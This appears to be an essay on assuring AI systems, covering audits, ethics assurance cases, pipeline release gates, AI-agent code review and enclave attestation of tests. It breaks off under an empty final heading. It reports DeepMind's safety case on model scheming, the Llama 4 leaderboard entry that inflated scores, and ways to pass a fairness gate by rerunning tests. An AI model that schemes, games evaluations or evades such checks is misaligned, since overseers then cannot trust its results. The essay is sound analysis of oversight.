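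Kun's definition of accountability in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) helps show how serious the objection is. Kun holds that someone is accountable only if a forum can demand information from them, discuss it with them, and impose a sanction. The forum can be inside the company, and one of Kun's examples is a manager who reviews developers' work. SMACTR's auditors can do the first two, probably better than any outsider could, but they cannot impose a sanction themselves. Their findings inform the leadership's decision, and the leadership can release the product anyway.

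A company could fix much of this by giving its auditors the power to block a release and recording each time they use it, though outsiders would still have to take the company's word. Raji and colleagues hope that third parties will use the audit documents for their own checks, but a company can keep them private. The alternative is to give an outside assessor inside access, as a US regulator required for Meta's privacy programme. The case for internal audits as a way to find problems before launch is strong, but an internal report is much weaker evidence for outsiders unless they can also see the test results and the model they came from.

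It is also unclear how well the framework works outside the paper. Company X and its clients are fictional, and no known published account describes a company taking a real product through all five stages, though Google may have done so privately. At least one component was in use on real products when the framework came out. VentureBeat's *Google researchers release audit framework to close AI accountability gap* reported that Google Cloud was using model cards for some of its models.

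## How the PRAISE pattern argues from evidence to ethical acceptability

Google's audit framework ends with a list of risks, and the company's leaders then decide whether the product is acceptable overall. An assurance case is a structured argument that sets out the reasoning for such a decision so that others can check it. It breaks a top claim about a system into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test result or other record to support.

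Most assurance cases are safety cases, which argue that something is safe. Britain's offshore oil industry had to adopt them after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*.

Suppose the top claim is that a lift is safe for eight people. The context is an office building where an engineer services the lift every year. The strategy is to go through each way the lift could hurt someone, which gives sub-claims such as "the cable will hold" and "the doors will not close on anyone". The evidence for the cable is a load test. If the owner stops the yearly service, the context no longer holds, so the argument fails even though the load test was sound.

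Many engineers draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s. Claims are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms and pieces of evidence are circles.

### The claims in PRAISE

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to ethics. Its pattern, PRAISE, is a reusable template that a team fills in for one system. The top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. Here, "ethically acceptable" means that the people the system affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it, an idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

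Four principles from medical ethics supply the main sub-claims:

- **Beneficence:** the system benefits the people it affects.
- **Non-maleficence:** it does them no unjustified harm, including discrimination and invasions of privacy.
- **Respect for autonomy:** it does not unduly limit their ability to decide and act for their own reasons.
- **Justice:** the distribution of benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy is equitable.

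Justice sits directly under the top claim. Three other arguments each produce a matrix, a table of who gains, who bears a risk, or whose autonomy the system limits. The justice argument then compares the three matrices. Transparency has a supporting role. It requires the team to give readers enough truthful, relevant and clear information about the system and the decisions behind it.

### One branch of the robo-taxi case

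Porter and colleagues illustrate PRAISE with an imaginary driverless taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a zone five miles wide. The taxis affect passengers, pedestrians, residents, human taxi drivers, the workers who build and run the service, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council.

One possible harm is bias against some pedestrians, which could arise if the taxi's vision model was trained on images that don't represent the people in the zone. The table traces this hazard for pedestrians in wheelchairs. Its claims follow the pattern, but the wheelchair example and the evidence are only illustrations, because Porter and colleagues leave the choice of evidence to the team.

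| Level | Claim | What the operator might file |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Using the taxis in this zone is ethically acceptable | Description of the service, the zone and the affected groups |
| Justice | The distribution of benefits, risks and limits on autonomy is equitable | The three matrices and the minutes of meetings with affected groups |
| Non-maleficence | The taxis cause no unjustified harm to groups at risk | The matrix of remaining risks |
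| Hazard | The operator has managed the risk of failing to notice wheelchair users | Record of retraining and the new test report |
| Kind | The team has classified the hazard correctly | Audit of the training images |
| Likelihood | The team has estimated correctly how often it will happen | Results of trial crossings, with the software's hash |
| Severity | The team has judged correctly how bad it would be | Analysis of injuries at the taxi's usual speeds |
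| Over time | The hazard will stay under control | Monitoring plan, then monthly logs |

The likelihood claim needs a lot of evidence. If the taxi detects the wheelchair user in all 300 trial crossings, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 such crossings a day, that would allow up to ten daily failures.

Suppose further trials bring the risk to wheelchair users down to a level the team considers tolerable. The team enters it in the risk matrix and, for the justice argument, identifies what wheelchair users get in return. They get nothing if the taxis have no ramps and the streets become no safer or cleaner. PRAISE does not allow any group to bear only risk, and groups that get very little benefit must receive compensation. Here the operator could fit ramps. If the team can't fix such a problem, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that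 deploying the system is not ethically acceptable.

The team must also check that the service doesn't entrench existing inequalities, for example by forcing low-income residents to travel further for an affordable ride. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups negotiate over the three matrices until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. They might agree that the operator will pay to retrain taxi drivers, or that the council will publish air-quality readings and reconsider the service if pollution exceeds an agreed limit.

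### Whether benefits to some can offset risks to others

A simple cost-benefit sum could justify the taxis because thousands of passengers save ten minutes, even if a few pedestrians are badly hurt. PRAISE prevents this by requiring a separate assessment of each group. This is an improvement, but the groups are still large, and a pedestrian who dies in a collision gets nothing from the cleaner air that pedestrians as a group enjoy. PRAISE also doesn't specify how much compensation is enough, so an operator could offer a token benefit and argue that the group no longer bears only risk.

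The test of reasonable rejection also leaves room for argument. It gives no one a veto, because Porter and colleagues accept that people may object unreasonably. A taxi driver who expects to lose work might therefore object and be told that the objection is unreasonable. Porter and colleagues worry that the parties with "the deepest pockets" could dominate the discussion, so they recommend adequate representation for the most vulnerable groups and the presence of an independent person, such as an ethicist. The file should also record each rejected objection, who rejected it and why, so that an assessor can tell whether the agreement was real.

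Porter and colleagues also ask whether the case should cover future generations, or the miners who dig up minerals for the taxis' chips, but they leave the question open. The justice argument is much easier to make if the case covers fewer groups.

### Turning a branch into a gate

PRAISE's only gate is the rule against deployment, but GSN has marks that a gate could use. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) explain that a hollow diamond marks a part of the argument as undeveloped. Reviewers can also attach a challenge to a claim and mark an argument as defeated. A challenge can be a rebuttal, which is an argument that the claim is wrong, or an undercutting fact, which weakens the support for the claim. A video of the taxi failing to detect a wheelchair user would rebut the claim that the hazard is under control. The discovery that all 300 trial crossings took place in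 dry weather would undercut it.

Before the taxis may drive on public roads, the gate could require that:

1. no claim in the wheelchair branch is still undeveloped;
2. every claim at the bottom links to evidence about the exact software version;
3. every challenge has a written answer, and someone other than the claim's author has accepted it;
4. a named person has signed the decision.

A later gate, before the taxis carry paying passengers, could require the whole justice argument.

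A program can check the first two conditions, except for the quality of the evidence. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a similar limit in existing review tools, which check an argument's structure but offer little help with its content and evidence.

The third condition is flawed because a branch may have no challenges only because nobody tried to challenge it. A team also has a reason not to record doubts if each one delays the release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets a more honest example. It presents a sample argument about cyberattacks, lists doubts about it, and says they make the argument incomplete. It also suggests a further doubt, that the argument counts only monetary harm. So the gate should also require a record of who looked for faults, for how long, and what they tried.

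### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, because fuel had reached a very hot air pipe. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case, finished the year before, should have identified this danger. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the official inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

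Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister and later a judge, led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists some of the false statements that he found in the safety case:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system detects and suppresses fires in the area | The area had no such system |
| The hot pipe is in use only when the engines start | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight |
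| Insulation keeps the pipe's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight |

Any crew member or maintainer could have corrected several of these, but none had a part in writing the case. Few people at the Nimrod's home base knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer, at the offices of the manufacturer, BAE Systems.

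*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the inquiry's executive summary, describes how the Nimrod safety case was approved. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that most likely destroyed the aircraft, and did not tell its customer how many it had left that way. The Ministry of Defence team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off without reading them at all. Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

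A gate that rejected cases with open hazards would have stopped BAE Systems from handing over the case. But it probably would not have saved the aircraft, because the ministry's team later rated the fatal hazard "tolerable", and the gate would then have let the case through. The case would also have gained credit for a fire-suppression system that did not exist, so someone needed to inspect the aircraft.

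In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted them to be short, written by the organisation responsible for the risk, and based on the knowledge of front-line crews. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety.

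Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod accident, perhaps too often. Wilkinson, replying to a critical paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, objects that it gives the accident too much weight and doesn't show that safety cases fail in general. One disaster can't show how many others safety cases have prevented. But there isn't strong evidence that safety cases work, either. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, who co-wrote the PRAISE paper, and colleagues ask how and under what circumstances the method meets the needs it should serve, and what research could settle the matter.

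### Arguing for one's own product

The Nimrod safety case was written to show that the aircraft was safe, and Haddon-Cave warns that a GSN diagram encourages this approach because it starts from the desired conclusion. PRAISE has the same weakness. A team that begins with "our taxis are ethically acceptable" will naturally look for evidence that they are, and may stop looking once every box in the diagram is filled.

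Porter and colleagues reply that a written argument is easier for others to challenge, and that affected people should help fill it in. This helps only if those people see the evidence and have time to study it. A stronger remedy is to pay someone to write a counter-case, an argument that the system should not go ahead. For the taxis, this person might start with rainy streets and wheelchair users rather than the team's own list of hazards.

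Diagrams can make a weak case look convincing. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN drawings several yards long, and cites a warning by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, that complicated pictures give both authors and readers too much confidence. A circle labelled "pedestrian trial" looks the same whether the trial covered 30 crossings or 30,000. The team could write the number of crossings, the weather and the software version inside the circle to make the gaps easier to see. But PRAISE also covers psychological harm, privacy invasion and limits on autonomy. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that how to measure these is still an open question, so the evidence for them will often be the weakest.

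### Cases for real AI systems

PRAISE's first real test involved Dora, an automated assistant that telephones National Health Service patients, most often after cataract surgery, and decides whether they need to speak to a clinician. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, worked through the pattern in four workshops. There was already good evidence of benefit. In one review of 742 completed calls, 60% of patients no longer needed an appointment. During the workshops, the team also identified an unexpected risk to the autonomy of the clinicians who work with Dora. This suggests that considering each principle in turn can reveal problems that a patient-safety review would miss. However, the results were interim, three of the six authors worked for Dora's developer, and sessions with a wider range of affected people had not yet taken place.

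Later work has extended the approach but has not properly tested whether it improves decisions. *E-LENS* (2025) links an ethics assurance case to requirements from the system's users, giving it traceability similar to that of IEEE 7000. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) tried a broader assurance framework on a tool that tags business documents and a system that allocates housing resources. It describes its evidence as exploratory, and interviewees raised concerns about the time and money that assurance takes.

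The most thorough published review concerns a safety case from Google DeepMind. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To do so, the argument runs, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests showed that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, had six people examine the argument for about a day a week over three months. They praised it as unusually explicit, then found serious gaps:

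- DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion.
- It was unclear whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools and memory.
- The tests gave moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use.
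- They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in its decision to deploy the model.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, which is a good counterexample because nobody needed stealth to release it. Their other main example, a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, is weaker because its losses of about $460 million fall below the reviewers' own threshold.

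Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, to counter the bias of a team defending its own work. This approach could make a reviewer too harsh, and DeepMind may hold documents that would answer some of the criticisms. Still, a gate that checked only that every claim had evidence beneath it would have missed all four gaps.

### Whether reviewers notice faulty arguments

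The DeepMind review shows that determined outsiders can find faults, but it doesn't show how many they missed. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known faults in an assurance case and count how many the reviewers found. Nobody seems to have published such a test for an ethics assurance case.

Reviewers of safety cases probably miss many flaws. Yu and colleagues mention an air traffic control safety case of more than 500 pages, with nearly 400 supporting documents. With that much to read, reviewers may spend their time working out what the argument is and then comment mainly on its presentation. The closest figures come from scientific peer review. In *PRISM* (2026), individual human reviews of research papers caught 31% of the critical flaws on a pooled list, while the best AI reviewer caught 64%. Safety cases are usually much longer than papers, so their human reviewers may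 catch an even smaller share.

AI reviewers may therefore help. Yu and colleagues had four language models review assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. The models could identify real problems but sometimes invented false ones or gave advice too general to use. Those models are well behind the best now available, so newer ones may do better. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) looks at 171 AI-written challenges to safety cases for a car's cruise control and CERN's particle collider. Human reviewers gave each part of a challenge 0 if it was missing, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. A gate could use the same scale to stop a team from filling its log with vague challenges that are easy to answer.

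Even a good AI reviewer can overlook a plain contradiction. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) planted 553 faults in the evidence for research claims and gave the same evidence to AI judges and a conventional program with fixed rules. The program caught every fault, while the AI judges caught about 60%. Some judges accepted a claim even though the evidence listed a counterexample. The faults were all ones that fixed rules could express, such as a mismatch between a claim and a recorded result. A program like this could reliably reject a taxi whose software differs from the version in the trial report. It would not detect that 300 crossings in dry weather are poor evidence for a rainy city unless someone had written a rule about rain.

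## Automated gates in the build pipeline

A build pipeline is a chain of programs that prepares the data, trains the model, tests it and puts it into service. It runs again whenever an engineer changes something, and it can stop if any step fails.

An automated pipeline repeats its checks on every version, while a person may forget one when a deadline is close. In *Towards a structured AI development lifecycle for reusable AI products*, Celepija, Lepri and Kazhamiakin divide AI development into 15 operations. Data validation and model validation, for example, each return a true or false result that determines whether the pipeline continues. The thresholds for passing are in a separate configuration file, so a team can change them without changing the test.

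### Three gates at four stages

*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes a "triple gate" at each of four stages, or twelve gates in all. The metric gate compares a measurement with a threshold. The governance gate covers legal and procedural duties, such as consent and human oversight. The eco gate compares energy use, carbon emissions and water use with a budget, so a fair and accurate model can still fail if it exceeds that budget.

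Catapang's main example is a customer-support chatbot that works in several languages. The limits are only examples, and each organisation would set its own.

| Stage | Metric gate | Governance gate | Eco gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Each language makes up at least 10% of the training text | Rights to the data, and consent | Energy for storing and preparing the data |
| Training | The gap between groups of customers is no more than 0.1 | Lawful handling of traits such as race or religion | Electricity and cooling water |
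| Release | The average toxicity score is below 0.05 on hostile prompts | Human sign-off for high-risk uses | Projected emissions |
| Monitoring | Users report no more than five harms a month | Deadlines for dealing with incidents | At most 50 kg of CO₂ equivalent per million queries |

Even a simple threshold needs exact wording. In one of Catapang's calculations, the chatbot recommends a refund to 65% of one group and 55% of another, a gap of 0.10. The rule flags any gap above 0.1. Catapang writes that it would flag this gap, but 0.10 is not above 0.1, so a program that followed the rule literally would pass the chatbot.

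The pipeline sends the gate the test results, the code version, a model identifier, the time, and the name of whoever started the run. The gate returns a signed decision with its reasons, a list of supporting files with their hashes, and an ID for the run. A pass lets the model move to the next stage, and a single breach is enough to block it. The gate can also throttle a model, limiting its use instead of stopping it. Catapang suggests this for a model that would exceed its carbon budget. The team could then shrink the model or send some queries to a smaller one.

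### The record for the hiring model

Each run also produces a manifest, a short machine-readable record for auditors. Version 1 of the hiring model, which has a selection ratio of 0.72, might produce the manifest below at the training stage, under a single audit ID. All details except the ratio and its threshold are illustrative.

| Field | Metric gate | Governance gate | Eco gate |
|---|---|---|---|
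| Metric | Selection ratio, women to men | Legal review of the use of gender data | Training emissions, kg of CO₂ equivalent |
| Value | 0.72 | True | 1.2 |
| Threshold | 0.80 | True | 5 |
| Decision | Block | Pass | Pass |
| Evidence | v1/selections.csv | v1/legal-review.pdf | v1/energy-log.csv |
| Time | 2 March 2026, 10:14 | 2 March 2026, 10:14 | 2 March 2026, 10:15 |
| Signer | Test server's key | Legal officer's key | Test server's key |

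Version 2 would get its own manifest, showing a ratio of 0.85 and a pass. Like other machine logs, these records are better evidence than a memo, but they leave out several things an assessor needs. The manifest has no field for the model's hash. The gate's reply includes hashes, so the assessor needs the reply too, and it must list the model file. The manifest also doesn't show how many applicants the test covered, or whether a threshold is a minimum or a maximum. Most importantly, it has no field to show that a blocked model was released anyway. To find such a case, the assessor would have to compare the blocked runs with the company's list of releases.

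Catapang reports no measurements for this implementation or any other part of the design, but outlines a future trial with 150 proposed changes and 40 incidents. Two reviewers would label each one safe or risky without seeing the gate's decision. The researchers would then count how often the gates blocked something safe or passed something risky.

Such a trial would be valuable because twelve gates could produce many false alarms. If each gate wrongly blocks 5% of sound models, the baseline rate in Catapang's plan, and the errors are independent, the gates will stop 46% of sound models at least once. A team that kept getting false alarms would soon want looser thresholds.

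### Why failed runs belong in the log

When a model fails the fairness check in Catapang's design, the gate blocks it and opens a repair ticket. A reviewer may approve the release only after "a fresh gate pass". The rule sets no limit on the number of attempts, so it is less strict than it sounds.

Suppose a hiring model would select 30% of male applicants and 22.5% of female applicants in the long run. Its true ratio is 0.75, so it should fail a gate that requires at least 0.80. But in a test on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the measured ratio depends partly on who is in the sample, and the model will reach 0.80 by chance about one time in five.

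If a model has a 20% chance of passing a gate on each independent sample, the chance that it fails on all five of five samples is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. It therefore has a 67% chance of passing at least once, although nobody has improved it. With ten samples, that chance rises to 89%.

If the team keeps only the passing run out of five, everything in the file is still genuine, including the hash, the applicants and the signature. An assessor who has all five results can combine them into one test on 5,000 men and 5,000 women, which this model would pass only about 3% of the time.

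Catapang's gates log their decisions, but the audit IDs are UUIDs, which aren't sequential, so a deleted run leaves no visible gap. Numbering the runs in order would help reveal deletions. The team could still try out samples on another computer before calling the gate, so the pipeline should draw each test sample itself and keep it from the team until the run. These measures would not stop a dishonest operator who controls the whole server, which is a problem for cryptography to address.

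### What happened when teams tried it

*Towards Trustworthy AI Engineering* (Helmer, Martens et al., 2024) describes a simpler approach at an IT provider that builds software for German health insurers and employs more than 1,500 people. The researchers who worked with the company were mostly from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems. The company already took its AI projects through seven levels, from first idea to production. At the gates between levels, the project team, managers or customers could end a project that fell short.

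The researchers wanted to build Fraunhofer's AI audit catalogue into these levels. The catalogue contains 242 requirements on subjects such as fairness, human control and data protection. The researchers found all of them relevant but thought so many would overwhelm the developers. They merged similar requirements into 82 tasks, assigned each task to a level, and rewrote the tasks as questions. "Analyse your training data for bias" became a question about whether bias could be an issue and, if so, what to do about it. Developers answer in a decision record, which lists who took part, the arguments for and against, the method, and the related requirements and files.

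Catapang's metric gate requires a passing result, but these records require only a documented decision, so a team could write that bias is not an issue and move on. However, an open question can reveal a problem that nobody has a metric for. In one project, the template led the developers to notice that their planned software would reach the third of four levels of autonomy, leaving people with limited control. They discussed the dangers, and their decisions influenced the design. Helmer and colleagues had tried the records in only two projects, both at an early stage, and no finished product had yet been audited.

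In *Agile V*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) give most of the work to AI agents. One agent writes the requirements and another builds the software. A separate agent writes the tests from the requirements alone, so that the tests don't just confirm whatever the code does. Other agents run the tests and write the audit documents. A person approves the requirements before building starts and the product before release.

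Koch and Wellbrock tested three hypotheses and report that the results support all of them:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The work produces audit documents as a by-product | Six types of document, including a test log and a risk register |
| Every requirement passes independently written tests | All 8 requirements and 54 tests passed, after repairs |
| Each cycle needs fewer than ten human prompts | Six prompts per cycle |

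The software was about 500 lines of code for testing electronic hardware, built in two cycles. It passed every test in the first cycle, but those tests were narrower and did not cover invalid input. In the second cycle, after a redesign, the checking agent found ten faults, six of them major, and the building agent repaired them.

The trial shows that the method can work on a small, well-defined job, but the hypotheses were easy to satisfy. A team that keeps repairing its software until every test passes will always reach 100%. Nobody planted faults in the code to see whether the tests would catch them, and no outside auditor judged the documents. Koch and Wellbrock estimate that the method cuts costs by a factor of 10 to 50, but they compared it with a calculated budget for a conventional team, not a real one. They acknowledge that they evaluated their own method on a single project. That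 project was purely technical, so it doesn't show how the method would handle a requirement such as fairness.

AI agents can also skip a gate that the pipeline doesn't enforce. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading application that an AI assistant wrote under one developer's direction. The application must never accept an AI-suggested grade unless the teacher acts. The developer traced this requirement through a written specification to tests confirming that no grade exists until the teacher does so.

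Every change was supposed to have a specification and tests, but at first this was only a convention. On one day, 5 of the assistant's 39 code changes had a specification. The developer then blocked the assistant from writing directly to the main copy of the code, which forced every change through a review step. After that, 22 of 27 changes had a specification and 26 had a test. This is a before-and-after comparison of one person's work, so it proves little by itself, but the difference is large. Five changes still had no specification, which suggests that the new gate did not check for one.

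### Decisions that code cannot make

Even an enforced gate can only run the tests that somebody has written. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) point out in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that a pipeline can confirm that the existing tests pass, but not that they are sufficient. Weber and colleagues had this problem when edits to one exam appeared in another. Several hundred tests had passed despite the fault before a person noticed it on the screen.

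In the hiring example, code can calculate the selection ratio of 0.72 and compare it with the threshold of 0.80. People have to decide whether the ratio is a good measure of fairness, whether 0.80 is strict enough, and whether there is a good reason to release a model that failed the check.

Catapang acknowledges that an organisation could choose lenient thresholds so that its gates rarely block anything. To guard against this, Catapang proposes recording the thresholds in a dated configuration file before testing, requiring a written reason for any later change, and having someone independent review the choice. These safeguards are sensible, but they work only if changes to the configuration file must also pass a gate.

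Catapang also names who signs when a gate fails. A responsible-AI reviewer handles unfairness, a safety lead handles toxic language, and the platform's owner handles an exceeded carbon budget. The reviewer cannot approve an unfair model until it passes a new run. When the carbon budget is exceeded, the owner records the trade-offs and signs the release record, and Catapang doesn't mention a new run. It may be reasonable to allow waivers for carbon and not for fairness, but the company should decide this before a product is waiting for release.

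In the hiring manifest, the test server's key signs the ratio, which helps to show where the number came from. The file also needs the signature of the person who chose the measure and the threshold, dated before the test, because a server can't take responsibility for the choice of measure. A waiver should have an expiry date, and ideally the signer would not be a manager whose bonus depends on the launch.

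### A complete trace of a bad release

Suppose the company releases version 1 despite the block. The company's records link the fairness requirement to the score of 0.72, the score to the model, and the model to a signed release. The trace is complete even though the release was unjustified.

Azarang's central distinction is between provenance, traceability and justifiability. Provenance concerns where something came from, traceability concerns how things relate to each other, and justifiability concerns whether the evidence available at the time supported the next step. Only a justifiability check can block a release. Some standards define traceability more ambitiously, for instance as the degree to which each part of a product "establishes its reason for existing". Azarang accepts those definitions but argues that no existing tool checks whether the records meet them.

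Azarang's own test has four conditions. The released file must be the one the team tested, and its settings and instructions must also match those tested. The evidence must come from that system, not an earlier one, and the records must show an authorised person's approval, dated after the evidence. This last check compares only the records, so it can't show whether the approver read the evidence. These conditions could catch many mix-ups, but none concerns the test result, so a gate also needs a rule that a result of 0.72 fails.

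Azarang also examined 15 public software projects that use attestation tools. Seven published only source code on the release page, so outsiders had no finished product there to compare with an attestation. Another seven had releases that Azarang could grade, and five of those had matching attestations.

A link can also be genuine without supporting the conclusion. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) covers automated job interviews in which a program checks that the quotations behind each assessment appear in the candidate's answers. The program flagged six of 648 assessments, and the check reduced disagreements with the reference ratings from nine to eight. Almost all the quotations were real, but a real quotation can be irrelevant or too weak to justify the rating, so someone still has to read it and decide whether it supports the rating.

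### Approval when AI agents write the code

This kind of reading takes time, and AI agents can now produce changes faster than people can review them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) reports on a mid-sized software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of proposed code changes to AI. By then there were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

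| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But the reversal rate is a weak test for an ethical requirement, because an unfair hiring model can run for years without drawing the complaints that would soon get a faulty payment page reversed.

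For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those asked, 71% said that their reviews now focused more on design and intent. This could help an ethical gate, because code can't judge design or intent. However, reviewers also described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, and those who used AI for reviews did not find it easier to keep up. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. A reviewer with ten hours can spend half an hour on each of 20 changes, but only 15 minutes on each if the number doubles.

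Romanchuk and Bondar call the eventual result "ritual review", in which people approve changes that they no longer have time to understand. The log records the approval but not the thought behind it. They argue that adding automated checks can make this worse, because a busy reviewer will look at the list of passed checks instead of the code. Their argument is theoretical, and He and colleagues' findings support it only in part. The typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. But AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance, so reviewers had not simply stopped reviewing.

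Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, propose that people inspect the evidence and reasons for relying on an agent's work instead of reading all of it. For the hiring model, a reviewer could study the test sample, the ratio and the reason for the threshold, and leave most of the code to automated tests. This is probably the only practical option with so much code, but it is risky if the agent that wrote the code also selects the evidence. Koch and Wellbrock's separate testing agent would reduce that risk.

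Companies can also ask for fewer approvals. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone responsible for a batch of changes or a whole system, and He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. A new button colour could skip review, but a change to the hiring model, its cut-off or its fairness threshold should not. For changes that need review, the log could also record when the reviewer opened the evidence and what questions they asked. If the approval came twelve seconds after the test report, an assessor would have reason to doubt that the reviewer had read it.

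## Cryptographic proof that a test was run

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose files anyone can download. Meta also entered a version of Maverick, different from the one it released, on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the leaderboard version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

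LMArena confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. It wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), they show the model giving longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the released version, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o. In Meta's defence, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". Users could not tell from that label that the score didn't apply to the version they could download.

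The votes were genuine, so an accurate log of them would not have revealed the problem. Voters needed to know which file had produced the answers. Anyone could hash the released files, but the customised model was private. If a company only reports a hash, outsiders have to trust that it matches the model that gave the answers. Cryptography can shift that trust from the developer to someone else, such as a chip maker.

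### A sealed computer inside a computer

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot see into. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the developer can load the model and the auditor can load the test questions into an enclave on a rented machine without revealing them to each other or to the cloud company.

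The enclave also has to prove which software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes the hash of the next layer before handing over control. The chip then signs the complete list of hashes, and this signed list is the enclave's attestation.

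Before sending any data, a cautious user sends the enclave a fresh random number. The signed report must include this number, so nobody can reuse an old report. The user then compares the hashes in the report with those of the software they expected. A hash alone shows only that the enclave is running some fixed program. If the program's source code is public and always builds into exactly the same file, anyone can rebuild it and check whether the hash matches.

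### From the audit to the user's screen

The protocol starts with an optional step for models that are too large for the enclave. The developer checks the enclave's attestation, encrypts the model and sends it in. The enclave quantises the model, rounding its numbers so that they take up less memory. It then publishes a signed statement with the hashes of both versions, so that others can confirm that the smaller one came from the original.

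For the audit, the developer loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads encrypted test code and test data that it has agreed on with a regulator. For the hiring model, these are the script that counts who is selected and the 2,000 applications. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops either side's code from tampering with the measurements. It reduces the results to a single score, signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the score and the statement in a public log. The signature has to cover the score as well as the hashes, or someone could swap the score later. Schnabl and colleagues say that it does, although in the step-by-step listing in their appendix it covers only the hashes, probably by mistake.

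The developer then serves the model to the public from another enclave. This enclave downloads the audit statements from the log, computes the hash of the loaded model, and shuts down if the hash doesn't match. A user can check the enclave's attestation before sending an encrypted question. The reply comes with a signed statement that links the question, the answer, the model's hash and its audit score. If the answer is harmful, the user can show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

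Meta could still have tuned a model for the leaderboard under this protocol. But the score would have carried that model's hash, and anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen that their copy was different. An employer using the hiring software could likewise check that its version 2 was the one the auditor tested, not the retrained model with the same name. The interview cut-off would need the same protection.

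### What the prototype cost

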